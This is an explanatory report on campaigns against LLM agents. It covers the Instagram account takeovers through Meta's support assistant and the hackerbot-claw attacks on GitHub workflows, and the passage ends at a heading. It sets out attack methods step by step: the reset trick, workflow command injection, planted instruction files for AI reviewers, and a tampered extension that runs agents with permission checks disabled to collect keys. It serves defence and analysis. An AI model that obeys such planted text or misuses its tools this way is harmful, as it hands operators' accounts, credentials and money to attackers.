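# Automated attack campaigns against LLM agents that combine request volume with tool misuse

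## What makes an attack on an AI agent a campaign

An LLM agent is a large language model with tools. The model itself only reads and writes text, but its developer connects it to software that carries out the actions specified in that text, such as sending email, running code, searching a database or changing an account. Companies use agents to deal with customers, review code and work through inboxes. The term has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal on a user's behalf.

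An attacker who deceives an AI agent gets it to take an action, such as making a payment or deleting a file, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would. Some of these attacks consist of one message. A campaign is a set of attempts, successful or not, by one attacker towards one goal, spread over requests, sessions, accounts or targets. Requests usually cost little and software can send them, so a campaign may need hardly more labour than a single attack. The attacker's gain from the extra requests depends on how agents work.

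### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides into six steps. The agent receives the user's request and a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. It may fetch reference material from a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. The model then writes a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. The surrounding software executes the call. The result is added as text to everything the model has read so far, and the loop starts again.

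In an invented example, an online shop has a refund agent with tools to look up orders, open attachments, issue refunds and send emails. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, finds that the kettle cost £40 and arrived last week, opens the customer's photograph, issues the refund and emails a confirmation. One request led to four tool calls, and at each step the model's choice depended partly on text that the previous step returned.

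That dependence makes the agent both useful and vulnerable. The text comes from the shop, the customer and files that anybody could have written, but it all reaches the model through one channel. In an ordinary program, a programmer can send a database its command and a stranger's data through separate inputs, so the data never runs as a command. An agent has a single context memory. Developers put markers between the parts, but Wang and colleagues explain that the model still processes the whole as one sequence, and untrusted text can resemble trusted text closely enough to draw the model's attention away from the system prompt.

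Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text to the agent, as a dishonest customer might in the shop's chat window. It is indirect when the agent reads the text in other material, such as an attachment, an email or a web page, in which case the person using the agent may be innocent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls the indirect form "agent hijacking" when it causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions.

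Tool misuse means getting an agent to use a tool it legitimately has for a purpose that its operator or user did not authorise. In a fraudulent refund, for example, the agent calls the refund system with valid credentials, so the payment looks like any other. According to training material from the security company Snyk, the problem arises even when an agent stays entirely within its permissions. Injection is a common route to tool misuse, but a customer can also cause it by lying. If a customer falsely claims that a kettle is broken and the agent refunds £40 without checking, the shop loses the money even though the customer injected no instructions.

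### What request volume does

Volume gives an attacker more tries against a defence that fails only sometimes. Suppose the refund agent wrongly approves one bogus claim in a hundred. Someone who submits a single bogus claim will probably get nothing, but someone who submits 300 can expect about three refunds, and the chance of getting at least one rises with every independent try. Even the same message can fail once and work later, because a model's output varies from run to run. CAISI measured the effect on an agent running a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% when the testers made 25 attempts at each. The model is old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the variation between runs that produced the increase also occurs in other models.

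An attacker also learns from repeated attempts. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 28 assume an attacker who has no access to the model's internals and sees only an answer, a score, or whether the attack succeeded. Such an attacker can often find out what works only by sending another request.

Once an attack works, the attacker can repeat it on many victims. Say the attacker finds that the refund agent accepts a certain kind of forged document as proof that a customer has changed bank cards. With 5,000 order numbers from a leaked file, the attacker can redirect 5,000 refunds without searching for another trick. The same trick may also work outside the shop. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks in a simulated office workspace, and the attacks also succeeded in simulated travel, banking and Slack environments. This suggests that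 an attacker can reuse a trick against many businesses that use the same model, without knowing much about each. All four environments ran on one model, so the result does not show that a trick will work on a different one.

A high volume of requests can also use up the operator's money or capacity, even if the agent never issues a wrongful refund. An attacker might send the shop's agent long, tangled complaints, each of which leads it to look up dozens of old orders and run a paid outside fraud check on every one. The shop gets the bill, and honest customers have to wait. In this kind of attack, a few requests can cause as much harm as many if each triggers enough tool calls.

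These effects leave different traces. A search for a weak spot fills the shop's records with refusals and an occasional success. Mass repetition leaves hardly any refusals, but a run of refunds that each look proper. An attack on the budget may contain no forbidden action. An alarm that counts refusals would therefore catch an attacker who is still searching but miss one who has already found a trick that works.

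### How the OWASP lists divide the problem

The standard vocabulary for these risks comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose ranked lists many developers use to set priorities. OWASP published its first Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025) and a new edition of its older Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security vendor Invicti, the LLM list covers a model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers a model as an actor with tools, memory and downstream consequences.

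The ingredients of a campaign appear under separate headings:

- Excessive agency, third on the 2026 LLM list, is the vulnerability that lets damaging actions follow from a model's "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs", in the wording that Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. Its causes are too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy.
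- Unbounded consumption, sixth on the same list, occurs when an application allows excessive and uncontrolled runs of the model. Attackers can then disrupt the service, inflict unsustainable costs or copy the model.
- Tool misuse and exploitation, second on the agentic list, covers agents that misuse legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excess privileges or poisoned inputs, in the summary from TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

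Excessive agency is a design flaw that exists before any attack. In the shop's case, the flaw is that its agent can pay out £5,000 without a human's approval. Tool misuse is an event, in this case the bad payment. OWASP's category is wider than the definition above because it includes accidents. Unbounded consumption is the absence of a limit. Other taxonomies make similar distinctions. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies "tool-call storms" as denial of service, and lists repeated attempts to get past a refusal and over-privileged tools as separate items under misuse.

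The categories do overlap. OWASP uses the term "loop amplification" for an agent that repeats tool calls without limit, using up resources or triggering actions on an unintended scale. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*, another vendor's article, illustrates it with an accident after which a company shut down its entire AI ordering system. According to SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications*, OWASP emphasises in the 2026 edition that the risks increasingly overlap.

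A developer who works down the lists one entry at a time can still leave a campaign plenty of room. The expected loss from a campaign of fraudulent refunds is roughly

n × p × d,

where n is the number of requests, p the share that succeed and d the loss from each success. Suppose the shop follows the advice on excessive agency and caps every refund at £40. That fixes d. Suppose it also sets a quota, as OWASP recommends against unbounded consumption, of 20 requests an hour for each customer account. An attacker with 500 accounts can send 10,000 requests an hour without breaking the quota. If one in a hundred succeeds, the shop loses £4,000 an hour while both controls work exactly as designed. What it lacks is a limit on the total, or somebody who notices that 500 customers are behaving like one.

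Another gap in request quotas is that one request can set off a long chain of tool calls. For this reason, the 2026 entry on unbounded consumption, as Invicti describes it, also calls for spending caps, controls based on how much text a model processes, and automatic cut-offs for runaway agents.

Criminals have long guessed passwords and tested stolen cards in bulk, and much of the defence against those attacks also applies to agents. But while a correctly built password check rejects a wrong password every time, an agent can reject a bad request 99 times and accept the identical request on the hundredth. An attacker can therefore succeed by repeating the same request, which makes the number of attempts part of the risk. When OWASP (2026) announced the new edition of the LLM list, its founder, Steve Wilson, said that security should assume AI will sometimes be fooled and should put enforceable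 controls around what it can reach and do.

It is harder to say how often campaigns happen. For the 2026 list, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. This incident data counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote of practitioners counted for the rest. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on the incident data alone, but the vote kept it first. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if victims never noticed the attacks. Either way, such databases are a poor measure of campaigns because they generally record a flaw once, however many victims an attacker used it on.

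### Attacks on agents and attacks by agents

Much public discussion of AI and crime concerns criminals who use agents to carry out attacks, such as breaking into ordinary computer networks. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as separate from agent security, which deals with harm that arises when someone deploys an agent for honest purposes. The distinction matters for defence because a company can change the tools and permissions of its own agent, but not those of an attacker's agent.

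A single event can still be both an attack on an agent and an attack by one. An attacker may use an agent to write, send and revise the messages that go to the shop's refund agent. A hijacked agent can also carry out further attacks for the attacker. One of the malicious tasks in CAISI's tests directed an agent to send a personalised phishing email to everyone its user was due to meet. One planted instruction would have led to attacks on all of those people, who had reason to trust the sender.

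### Who can see a campaign

Several parties handle a campaign's traffic, and each may see only part of it. The provider is the company that runs the model for many customers. The deployer, here the shop, builds an agent on that model and gives it tools.

The deployer has the closest view because it can log each message, each tool call with its arguments and each result, and compare them with its own records to check whether a refund was due. Zhang and colleagues list what to record at every stage, including where retrieved text came from and whether a tool's output, which should be data, reads like instructions. Some of their signals appear only when conversations are compared. For example, a document that keeps appearing in unrelated users' search results may have been planted. But the shop cannot see the same attacker trying the same trick on other shops.

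The model provider serves many accounts, so a pattern that appears once at each of fifty businesses may appear fifty times in its records. But it has less context for judging the requests. The text of a tool call passes through the model, but the provider doesn't have the shop's order records to check whether the kettle was really broken. It also may not be able to tell the shop's customers apart, because their messages can all arrive under the shop's own account. The provider would then see one busy client where the shop sees the attacker's 500 customer accounts. If a deployer runs a downloadable model on its own machines, no provider sees the requests at all.

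The victim often sees neither the requests nor the tool calls. A customer whose refund went to a stranger's card knows only that the money hasn't arrived, and may blame the bank. With indirect injection, even the agent's user may notice nothing, because the planted text is in a file that only the agent opened and the final answer can look normal.

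## The takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant for password resets. They didn't need the owners' passwords or access to their mailboxes. The assistant could start a reset, and the software behind it failed to check that the email address the attacker supplied belonged to the account. Once attackers knew this, each further request could give them another account.

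### What the assistant could do

Meta tested the assistant in late 2025 and launched it widely in March 2026, promising to resolve account problems "from start to finish" and typically reply in under five seconds (Meta, 2026). The assistant could reset passwords and update profile settings, at first on Facebook and later on Instagram. Meta's product page also lists changing contact information and helping users regain access to an account.

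Most people who ask for such changes have already logged in, and their login determines which account they may alter. Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in, starting with select cases in the US and Canada. These users have to name the account they want to recover, and a stranger can name it just as easily. The system therefore has to verify that the person asking owns the account before granting access.

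No Meta employee or contractor took part in the chats, according to TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026). Thieves who wanted a valuable Instagram username previously had to deceive its owner, take over the owner's phone number or bribe someone at a telecom company.

### How a request became a password reset

*Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) describes the method shown in a video posted on X. The attacker first used a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the account's owner and avoid Instagram's automated protections. The attacker then asked the assistant to add a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a verification code to that address, the attacker copied the code into the chat, and a button for resetting the password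 appeared. TechCrunch confirmed that the code had reached the mailbox shown in the video.

The code proved only that the attacker could read mail at the new address. To establish whether that address had any connection with the account, the system would have had to compare it with the one Instagram already held.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the same gap in the recovery tool, which Meta calls High Touch Support. Users who are locked out can ask the tool to email them a password reset link. Because of a bug "in a separate code path", the system sent the link to whatever address the person gave, instead of rejecting any address not already on the account. The video shows a code and a button rather than a link.

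A new password let attackers into an account only if its owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from the owner's phone. Meta's letter and the attackers both contradict The CyberSec Guru's claim, in the anonymous blog post *The Meta AI exploit*, that the attack also got around this protection. The attackers who released a video of the method said it failed against every account with two-factor authentication, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026). Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* adds that attackers could still request resets for such accounts but could not take them over.

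### From first abuse to repair

Meta put the start of the breach at 17 April and its discovery at 31 May, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Some attackers probably knew of the flaw earlier. GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts*, which summarises reporting by The New York Times, dates the hackers' discovery of the flaw to March. Engadget cites a finding by the news site 404 Media that Telegram users had discussed it since March. A few people may have tested the flaw for some weeks before widespread thefts began, or Meta's start date may be too late.

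Krebs on Security reports that word of the method began to spread on several Telegram channels on Sunday 31 May, and that attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official with pro-Iranian images. Meta disputed that the Obama account was among the victims. Other people complained on Reddit and X that they had lost their accounts. In its letter, Meta says it discovered the abuse on 31 May but does not explain how. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* made the story public on Monday 1 June, and Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the same day that the company had already fixed the problem.

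Sources disagree on when Meta fixed the flaw. According to the letter, Meta disabled the tool, removed the faulty code and cancelled outstanding reset links on the day it found the abuse. Yet TechCrunch reported new complaints from users on Tuesday 2 June, along with claims on Telegram that the trick still worked, though it cautioned that the same technique might not explain every case. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports an unconfirmed claim by some developers that Meta had removed only a button and left the underlying interface reachable. The CyberSec Guru, an anonymous blog, dates an emergency patch to Friday 29 May, two days before Meta says it knew of the attack. The letter is better evidence than the blog because it is a formal notice to a state authority, but it is still Meta's own account.

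Stone told TechCrunch that Meta secured the affected accounts on Monday and then began sending password reset emails. Meta sent victims formal notices on 19 June, according to the Maine listing.

### About 450 accounts a day

This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* first made public the count of 20,225 accounts. Over the 45 days from 17 April to 31 May, that averages about 450 accounts a day, or about one every three minutes.

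The true number of thefts may be lower than Meta's count, which covers users whose password the tool had reset, who had no second factor and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. SecurityWeek noted that some of those logins may have come from the rightful owners. Attackers tried to take over a larger number of accounts, more than 34,000 according to internal Meta documents cited in The Star's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times report. That would be about 755 a day.

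Neither average would show a late surge. For example, if half of the 20,225 takeovers happened in the last two days, the earlier rate was about 235 a day.

It is not known how far the attackers automated the work. Meta's letter does not mention scripts or other software that sent the requests, and Reuters' *Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) could not identify the attackers. The number of takeovers is consistent with both manual and automated work. If each account took five minutes, 450 takeovers a day would require 37.5 hours of work, which five people could manage by hand, though a script could have done it with less labour.

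The CyberSec Guru wrote that the attackers targeted valuable usernames and denied that this was a "mass spray attack". Short names and common first names sell well, and Krebs on Security reports that attackers put the resale value of the accounts they took at more than half a million dollars. But 20,225 accounts is a lot for an attack aimed only at rare names. The CyberSec Guru also claims that when Instagram asked for proof of identity, attackers used AI to turn public photographs into fake selfie videos. If so, they had automated at least one part of the attack.

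The total may also combine the work of several groups that had learned the same trick, rather than a single campaign. People who deface a government account want publicity, which is a different motive from stealing usernames to resell for money.

### Prompt injection or a missing check

Cybersecurity experts told Reuters that the attack was a prompt injection. The CyberSec Guru, a blog, also argues this, because an outsider typed instructions in plain language and the assistant used its own privileges to carry them out. The blog calls this a "confused deputy", a term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy for a program tricked into using its powers on an outsider's behalf.

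The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection, because Meta had connected a chatbot to a system that let it skip the whole recovery process, and people had asked it to. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift similarly told Reuters that the problem was privileged actions without privileged access controls. In its letter, Meta also placed the fault outside the assistant, which it said "functioned as intended".

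The two sides use different labels but partly agree, since the CyberSec Guru also blames the lack of a hard check before the reset. They disagree about whether the attacker had to turn the model against its developer's instructions. In the video, the attacker made the kind of request the tool was built to handle, but lied about who was making it.

Outsiders have not seen the assistant's instructions, so Meta may have told the model to verify addresses and the model may have failed to do so. But Meta says the check was missing from ordinary code, and it plans to fix the problem there. Although Meta has an interest in defending its AI products, its explanation fits the video, in which the attacker used no elaborate deception. The missing check explains the incident better than prompt injection does.

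How the attack is classified affects the remedy. Training the model to recognise manipulative messages, as Meta might do if the problem were prompt injection, would have done little here because an honest user who had lost access to their email could have sent the same words.

In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for account recovery. He wrote that Meta had probably blocked this particular tactic, but that many others remain and "cannot be blocked as a class". This is a strong objection to letting a model decide who owns an account, but a much weaker one to an assistant that only passes requests to software that makes the decision.

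### A check outside the model

In such software, the model could call a password reset function with the account name and an email address, and the function would refuse to send anything if that address differed from the one on file. An attacker's wording could still influence what the model requests, but it would not affect the comparison. A simpler version would accept only the account name and always send the link to the address on file, so the model can't supply a wrong one.

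In the formula for expected loss, n × p × d, the success rate p was presumably close to one for Instagram accounts without a second factor, because the reports describe a trick that worked on the first request. The number of victims therefore grew in direct proportion to the number of requests. A working check reduces p to zero for this trick, so the loss is zero however many requests the attacker sends. Attacks that succeed only sometimes are harder to stop. If a defence cuts p from 10% to 1%, a patient attacker can cause the same loss by sending ten times as many requests.

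Two-factor authentication applied this principle during the incident. The login system required a second proof of identity regardless of what had happened in the chat, and the attackers failed to take over accounts that had it enabled. These accounts may also explain part of the gap between the 34,000 accounts attacked and the 20,225 taken over, though this is an inference.

A check protects only the code paths that run it. Meta's bug affected one code path, and the company told Nebraska that it was reviewing similar recovery processes across its platforms. The comparison also would not help an owner whose mailbox the attacker already controlled.

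People who really have lost their old mailbox are harder to handle, because a strict match would lock them out for good. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) describes other evidence that the company uses in recovery, including familiar devices, familiar locations and an optional selfie video. Ordinary software can enforce rules about such evidence, but an attacker can fake some of it. The attackers here faked a location with the VPN and, if the blog is right, also faked selfies. Once the system accepts evidence of this kind, p is no longer zero and the number of attempts matters again.

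### What the counts could have shown

Meta has not said which records might have exposed the abuse before 31 May, so the signals below are inferences from how the attack worked.

The clearest signal would have been the number of reset links sent to addresses that were not already on the account. Under Meta's own rule that number should be zero, so a single case would have justified an investigation, even without a baseline for normal activity. The live system had failed to compare the addresses, but a separate audit could have done so every night using the logs.

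The daily number of recovery email changes would have been a weaker signal, because an extra 450 could go unnoticed on a service of Instagram's size. They would be easier to notice among changes made through the new assistant alone, particularly if Meta still offered it to only some locked-out users.

Meta could also have counted password resets made within minutes of an email address change. Honest users who have lost access to a mailbox produce the same sequence, so an alert based on this count would have produced false positives. A username change soon afterwards would have been stronger evidence of theft. Thousands of the affected accounts had their usernames changed or their owners temporarily locked out, according to Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). Meta could have linked separate chats if the same new email address or network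 connection appeared in many recoveries.

Meta had advertised a similar ability in the March post that launched the assistant. The post described an AI system that stopped a takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a new password and edits to the profile, each harmless on its own. The attackers' VPN would have weakened the location signal. It is unclear whether the system examined resets that came through the assistant.

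Complaints may also warn of an attack. But 404 Media reported that victims said they had no way to reach a human, so a support worker at Meta may never have had the chance to notice that many people were reporting the same problem.

### Whether other support agents share the weakness

After the incident, Meta paused one experiment, called "IG Forgot Password Chat", and left its other AI products running, according to internal documents quoted in The Star's reprint.

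Engin Kirda, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Reuters that the problem was not specific to Meta. Limited later evidence supports this view. Renascence's *AI Customer Service Agents Vulnerable to MFA Bypass, OTP Theft* (2026), a consultancy's briefing from September, relays reports from two security news sites that researchers had manipulated customer-service agents into bypassing two-factor checks and revealing one-time passcodes. Such an agent is more dangerous than the one at Instagram, where two-factor authentication still blocked the attackers. The briefing names no affected product and gives no success rate, so it doesn't show how common the weakness is.

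## The hackerbot-claw campaign against GitHub repositories

From 21 February to 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw searched public software projects for vulnerable automation and attacked at least seven of them. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. Software did much of the work of finding a weakness in each project and fitting the attack to it. The Instagram attackers didn't have to adapt their attack this way, because the same trick worked on many accounts.

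Most targets were automated workflows that did not use AI, and the attacker compromised nearly all of them. The attacker also tried to manipulate AI agents that handle strangers' contributions, but failed.

### How a stranger's contribution can run code

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories. Anyone can copy a public repository, change the copy and open a pull request, which is a request for the owners to accept the change. Many owners use GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, to run a workflow on each pull request, for example to check its quality or formatting. The workflow receives a token, a temporary credential that lets it post comments or, with wider permissions, change the project's code.

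A workflow is vulnerable when it has the owners' permissions and runs something the outsider supplied. Some of the attacked workflows ran a script from the outsider's copy. Others inserted the name of a file or branch into a command, so an attacker could hide further commands in the name. Both flaws are old and well documented, and automatic scanners can find them. The security company BoostSecurity notes in its investigation, *MegaGame10418*, that its scanner had flagged the flaw in Trivy, one of the victims, in November 2025, three months before the attack.

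### A wide search and a few targets

The main report on the campaign is *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), by Varun Sharma, co-founder of the security company StepSecurity. It describes a bot that worked from an index of weaknesses with 9 classes and 47 sub-patterns. The bot scanned repositories for matches, checked them and then tried to exploit them. SC Media's *AI bot facilitates sweeping GitHub repository compromise* reports that the bot's account claimed to have scanned about 47,391 repositories.

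Sharma counted more than 12 pull requests. Datadog, a monitoring company and one of the targets, later used the account's activity log to count 16 pull requests, two issues (bug reports) and eight comments across nine repositories (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, *When an AI agent came knocking*). If the figure for the scan is right, fewer than one in 5,000 scanned repositories was attacked.

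Almost all of the volume therefore came from scanning. Anyone can read the files in a public repository, so a scan gives the owners little to notice. By the time the attacker sent a pull request, the scan had already identified the project as likely to be vulnerable.

Sources disagree about how far the bot worked alone. Sharma calls it autonomous. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, an analysis for the company Pillar Security, found signs of heavy automation, such as a gap of 11 seconds between copying a repository and uploading the first change. But Cohen also found ten manual triggers in the account's own workflows, grouped into four working sessions, and concluded that a person chose the targets and the strategy while a model wrote and sent the attacks. Cohen's conclusion fits the evidence better than full autonomy does. The claim that the model was Opus 4.5 comes from the account's own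 profile.

### How many attacks ran code

Sharma's article gives three different counts of the repositories where the attacker managed to run code: at least four of seven in the opening, at least six in a later list, and five in the closing summary. The article is dated 1 March but covers an attack on 2 March, so Sharma evidently updated only some parts. The latest figure, at least six, includes RustPython, where the attacker's command started to run but failed before it could download anything. Excluding RustPython gives five.

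Cohen was stricter and counted only three confirmed cases out of six targets, with Datadog and Microsoft as unconfirmed. Datadog has since confirmed that the attacker ran code in its workflow. That makes four certain cases, one probable and one partial:

| Repository | Weakness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Workflow ran the outsider's code | Code ran and sent out a token |
| akri | Workflow ran the outsider's script | Code ran |
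| Trivy | Workflow ran the outsider's code | Attacker stole a credential and took over the repository |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | Commands hidden in a file name | Code ran and added a harmless change on a side branch |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Commands hidden in a branch name | Code probably ran |
| RustPython | Commands hidden in a branch name | Command started but failed |
| ambient-code/platform | Instructions planted for an AI reviewer | Agent refused |

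### Six tries at awesome-go

The attacker was most persistent with awesome-go, a very popular list of software for the Go programming language. Its quality check ran code from every pull request. Sharma reports six attempts over 18 hours and says the first four failed because of problems fetching the code. Cohen interprets those four as probes, since the attacker sent them within half an hour and each closed within a minute. The attacker sent a fifth pull request that evening, which ran code. Eleven minutes later, a sixth sent the workflow's token to the attacker's server.

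The token allowed its holder to change the project's code and merge pull requests. It would have expired after about an hour, and nobody has established whether the attacker used it.

Unlike an agent, an ordinary workflow generally handles identical input the same way each time, so the attacker had to revise the pull request for the attack to succeed. Failed attempts hardly hindered the attacker, because the project kept running its check on whatever the account sent next.

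### The damage at Trivy

Trivy is a free tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities, and many companies run it automatically. Its flawed workflow had access to a personal access token, which lasts longer than a workflow's own token and, in this case, gave much wider access. The attacker used it to make the repository private, put an empty one in its place and delete years of releases. Cohen counts 97 deletions, while InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* gives 178.

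The attacker also published a tampered version of Trivy's extension for the code editor VS Code. The extension tried to start five AI coding assistants with their permission checks switched off and instructed them to collect passwords and keys. Cohen found no public trace of a successful theft by this method.

Sharma attributes the stolen credential to hackerbot-claw's pull request of 28 February, but the maintainers' audit logs suggest an earlier theft. According to their timeline, relayed in Robert's *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, somebody was already using the credential at midday on 27 February, more than 15 hours before that pull request. A different account, MegaGame10418, had attacked the same workflow just after midnight on the 27th. This was probably the attack that exposed the credential, and a defender tracking only the name hackerbot-claw would have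 missed it. The maintainers believe the same attacker probably ran both accounts. BoostSecurity found that MegaGame10418 had tried a similar injection on another company's test repository a month earlier.

Aqua replaced its credentials after the attack but missed some, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). On 19 March an attacker used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy and redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub add-on to code that stole credentials. GitHub's security advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), treats this as a continuation of the February attack and puts the exposure that day at 3 to 12 hours, depending on the component. Any project that fetched the add-on by one of those labels during that time ran the attacker's code, so the attacker could reach many victims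 with a single stolen credential.

The March malware carried the name of a known criminal group, TeamPCP. Aqua thinks the label could be genuine or meant to mislead, so it is unclear whether the person behind hackerbot-claw also carried out the second attack.

### The AI reviewer at ambient-code

The ambient-code/platform project used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review pull requests. Claude Code reads an instruction file in which the owners describe how the project works and how the agent should behave. The agent gives this file much more authority than it gives the code under review.

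The project's workflow fetched the contributor's copy of the repository, including the contributor's version of that file, so an outsider could write text that reached the model as if the owners had written it. The workflow also had permission to change the project's code, and one setting let any GitHub user start it. The software logged a security warning about that setting but still ran. Sharma notes that Anthropic's documentation recommends none of these choices.

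On 28 February the attacker opened a pull request that replaced 109 lines of project information with instructions for the agent to add a message to the project's front page, save the change to the repository and post a comment approving the pull request. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, instead began its review with a warning that the file contained a prompt injection. Twelve minutes later the attacker tried again, presenting the instructions as routine review guidelines. Claude refused again and advised the owners not to merge the change.

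According to a record of the second review, the agent loaded the planted file, then five genuine project guidance files, and then read the list of changes in the pull request. In its written reasoning, it identified the planted instructions as the "new, malicious version from this PR". The review took 89 seconds and 14 tool calls, and cost $0.39.

Even if the model had obeyed, it could not have edited the front page or saved a change. The owners had allowed it to run only shell commands for viewing a pull request and its changes, listing issues and posting comments. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its job requires. A successful attack could only have made the agent post the false approval, though that might still have persuaded a hurried maintainer to accept bad code.

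### How much the refusals show

Sharma concludes that Claude's detection was the only defence in the campaign that worked. But two refusals are weak evidence of how well Claude would resist an attacker who keeps trying. An attack that succeeds one time in ten will fail twice in a row 81% of the time.

Datadog's retrospective reports that Claude ignored two more attempts to manipulate it. On 27 February the attacker filed two issues in the repository of the company's main monitoring program, where a workflow used Claude to send new issues to the right team. The planted text told Claude to label every open issue and to edit the file that determines who must review code. It also mentioned some of the workflow's defensive instructions, which the attacker had evidently studied.

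The attacker made two attempts on each of two agents and pursued neither as persistently as awesome-go. The campaign shows that an attacker can exploit ordinary workflow flaws with a wide search and some revision, and that this agent withstood two attempts. It did not test whether many more attempts would have succeeded against the agent. Hamsen and colleagues warn against relying on refusal, citing Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6.

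The attacker's requests were also conspicuous, since few owners would ask a code reviewer to deface their front page. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., 2026) tested less obvious requests by running real GitHub workflows on temporary repositories. In one test, a pull request added a security flaw and an instruction file saying that a separate team reviewed that kind of code. Claude left the flaw out of its review, but reported it when the file was absent.

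That attack and another that used the instruction file to steal a token both worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but failed on the newer Opus 4.7. The team did not test Sonnet 4.6, the model used at ambient-code. It ran each attack five times, and five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 43%, so the Opus 4.7 result is encouraging but far from proof of safety.

Isbarov and colleagues argue that once the software loads an instruction file from an outsider's copy of the project, the model cannot distinguish it from instructions the owners wrote. At ambient-code the model did detect the replacement, apparently because the list of changes showed that the pull request had replaced the file. A safer design would load the instruction file only from the owners' version of the project, so that safety would not depend on the model detecting a replacement.

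Other prompt injections have worked on agents of this kind. In April 2026, SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reported that the researcher Aonan Guan had used GitHub comments to hijack code agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

### What a list of permitted tools can miss

Isbarov and colleagues also measured how much restricting tools helps. Nine attacks worked on workflows without defences. Removing shell access stopped the four that stole credentials, but not the four that distorted the review or the one that only increased the bill. It also broke one of five legitimate tasks because that task needed the shell.

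A tool can also have more access than its name suggests. In June 2026 Microsoft described such a flaw in the GitHub action that runs Claude Code, the same one Datadog used. Anthropic had set up the action to run shell commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with secrets removed. But the agent's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the main process, where the project's secret key for Anthropic's service was available.

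Microsoft built a test workflow and planted an instruction disguised as a compliance check. The agent read the key and wrote it out in an altered form, which neither the model nor GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets detected. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May by blocking the tool's access to the sensitive system files.

This makes the short list at ambient-code less reassuring. The reviewer there could read files and post public comments, and its workflow held a credential for Claude Code. If the same gap existed in February, an agent that obeyed a planted instruction might have published that credential without using any forbidden command.

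Microsoft recommends that no agent have all three of untrusted input, access to secrets and the ability to make changes or communicate externally. Hamsen and colleagues suggest limiting what each tool can do as well as which tools the agent can use, for example by letting it read one named file instead of any file. They also advise running the model in a workflow step that holds no sensitive secrets, so that an agent that obeys an attacker can leak little.

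Many projects have yet to take such precautions. Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to the Claude action in September 2026. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 13,392 workflows that use AI and confirmed 496 exploitable weaknesses. It also examined 1,033 ready-made components for such workflows and found that only 21 had an explicit setting for who may trigger them. The workflow files are public, so an attacker could search them for these weaknesses, as hackerbot-claw did for the older kind.

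### How defenders noticed

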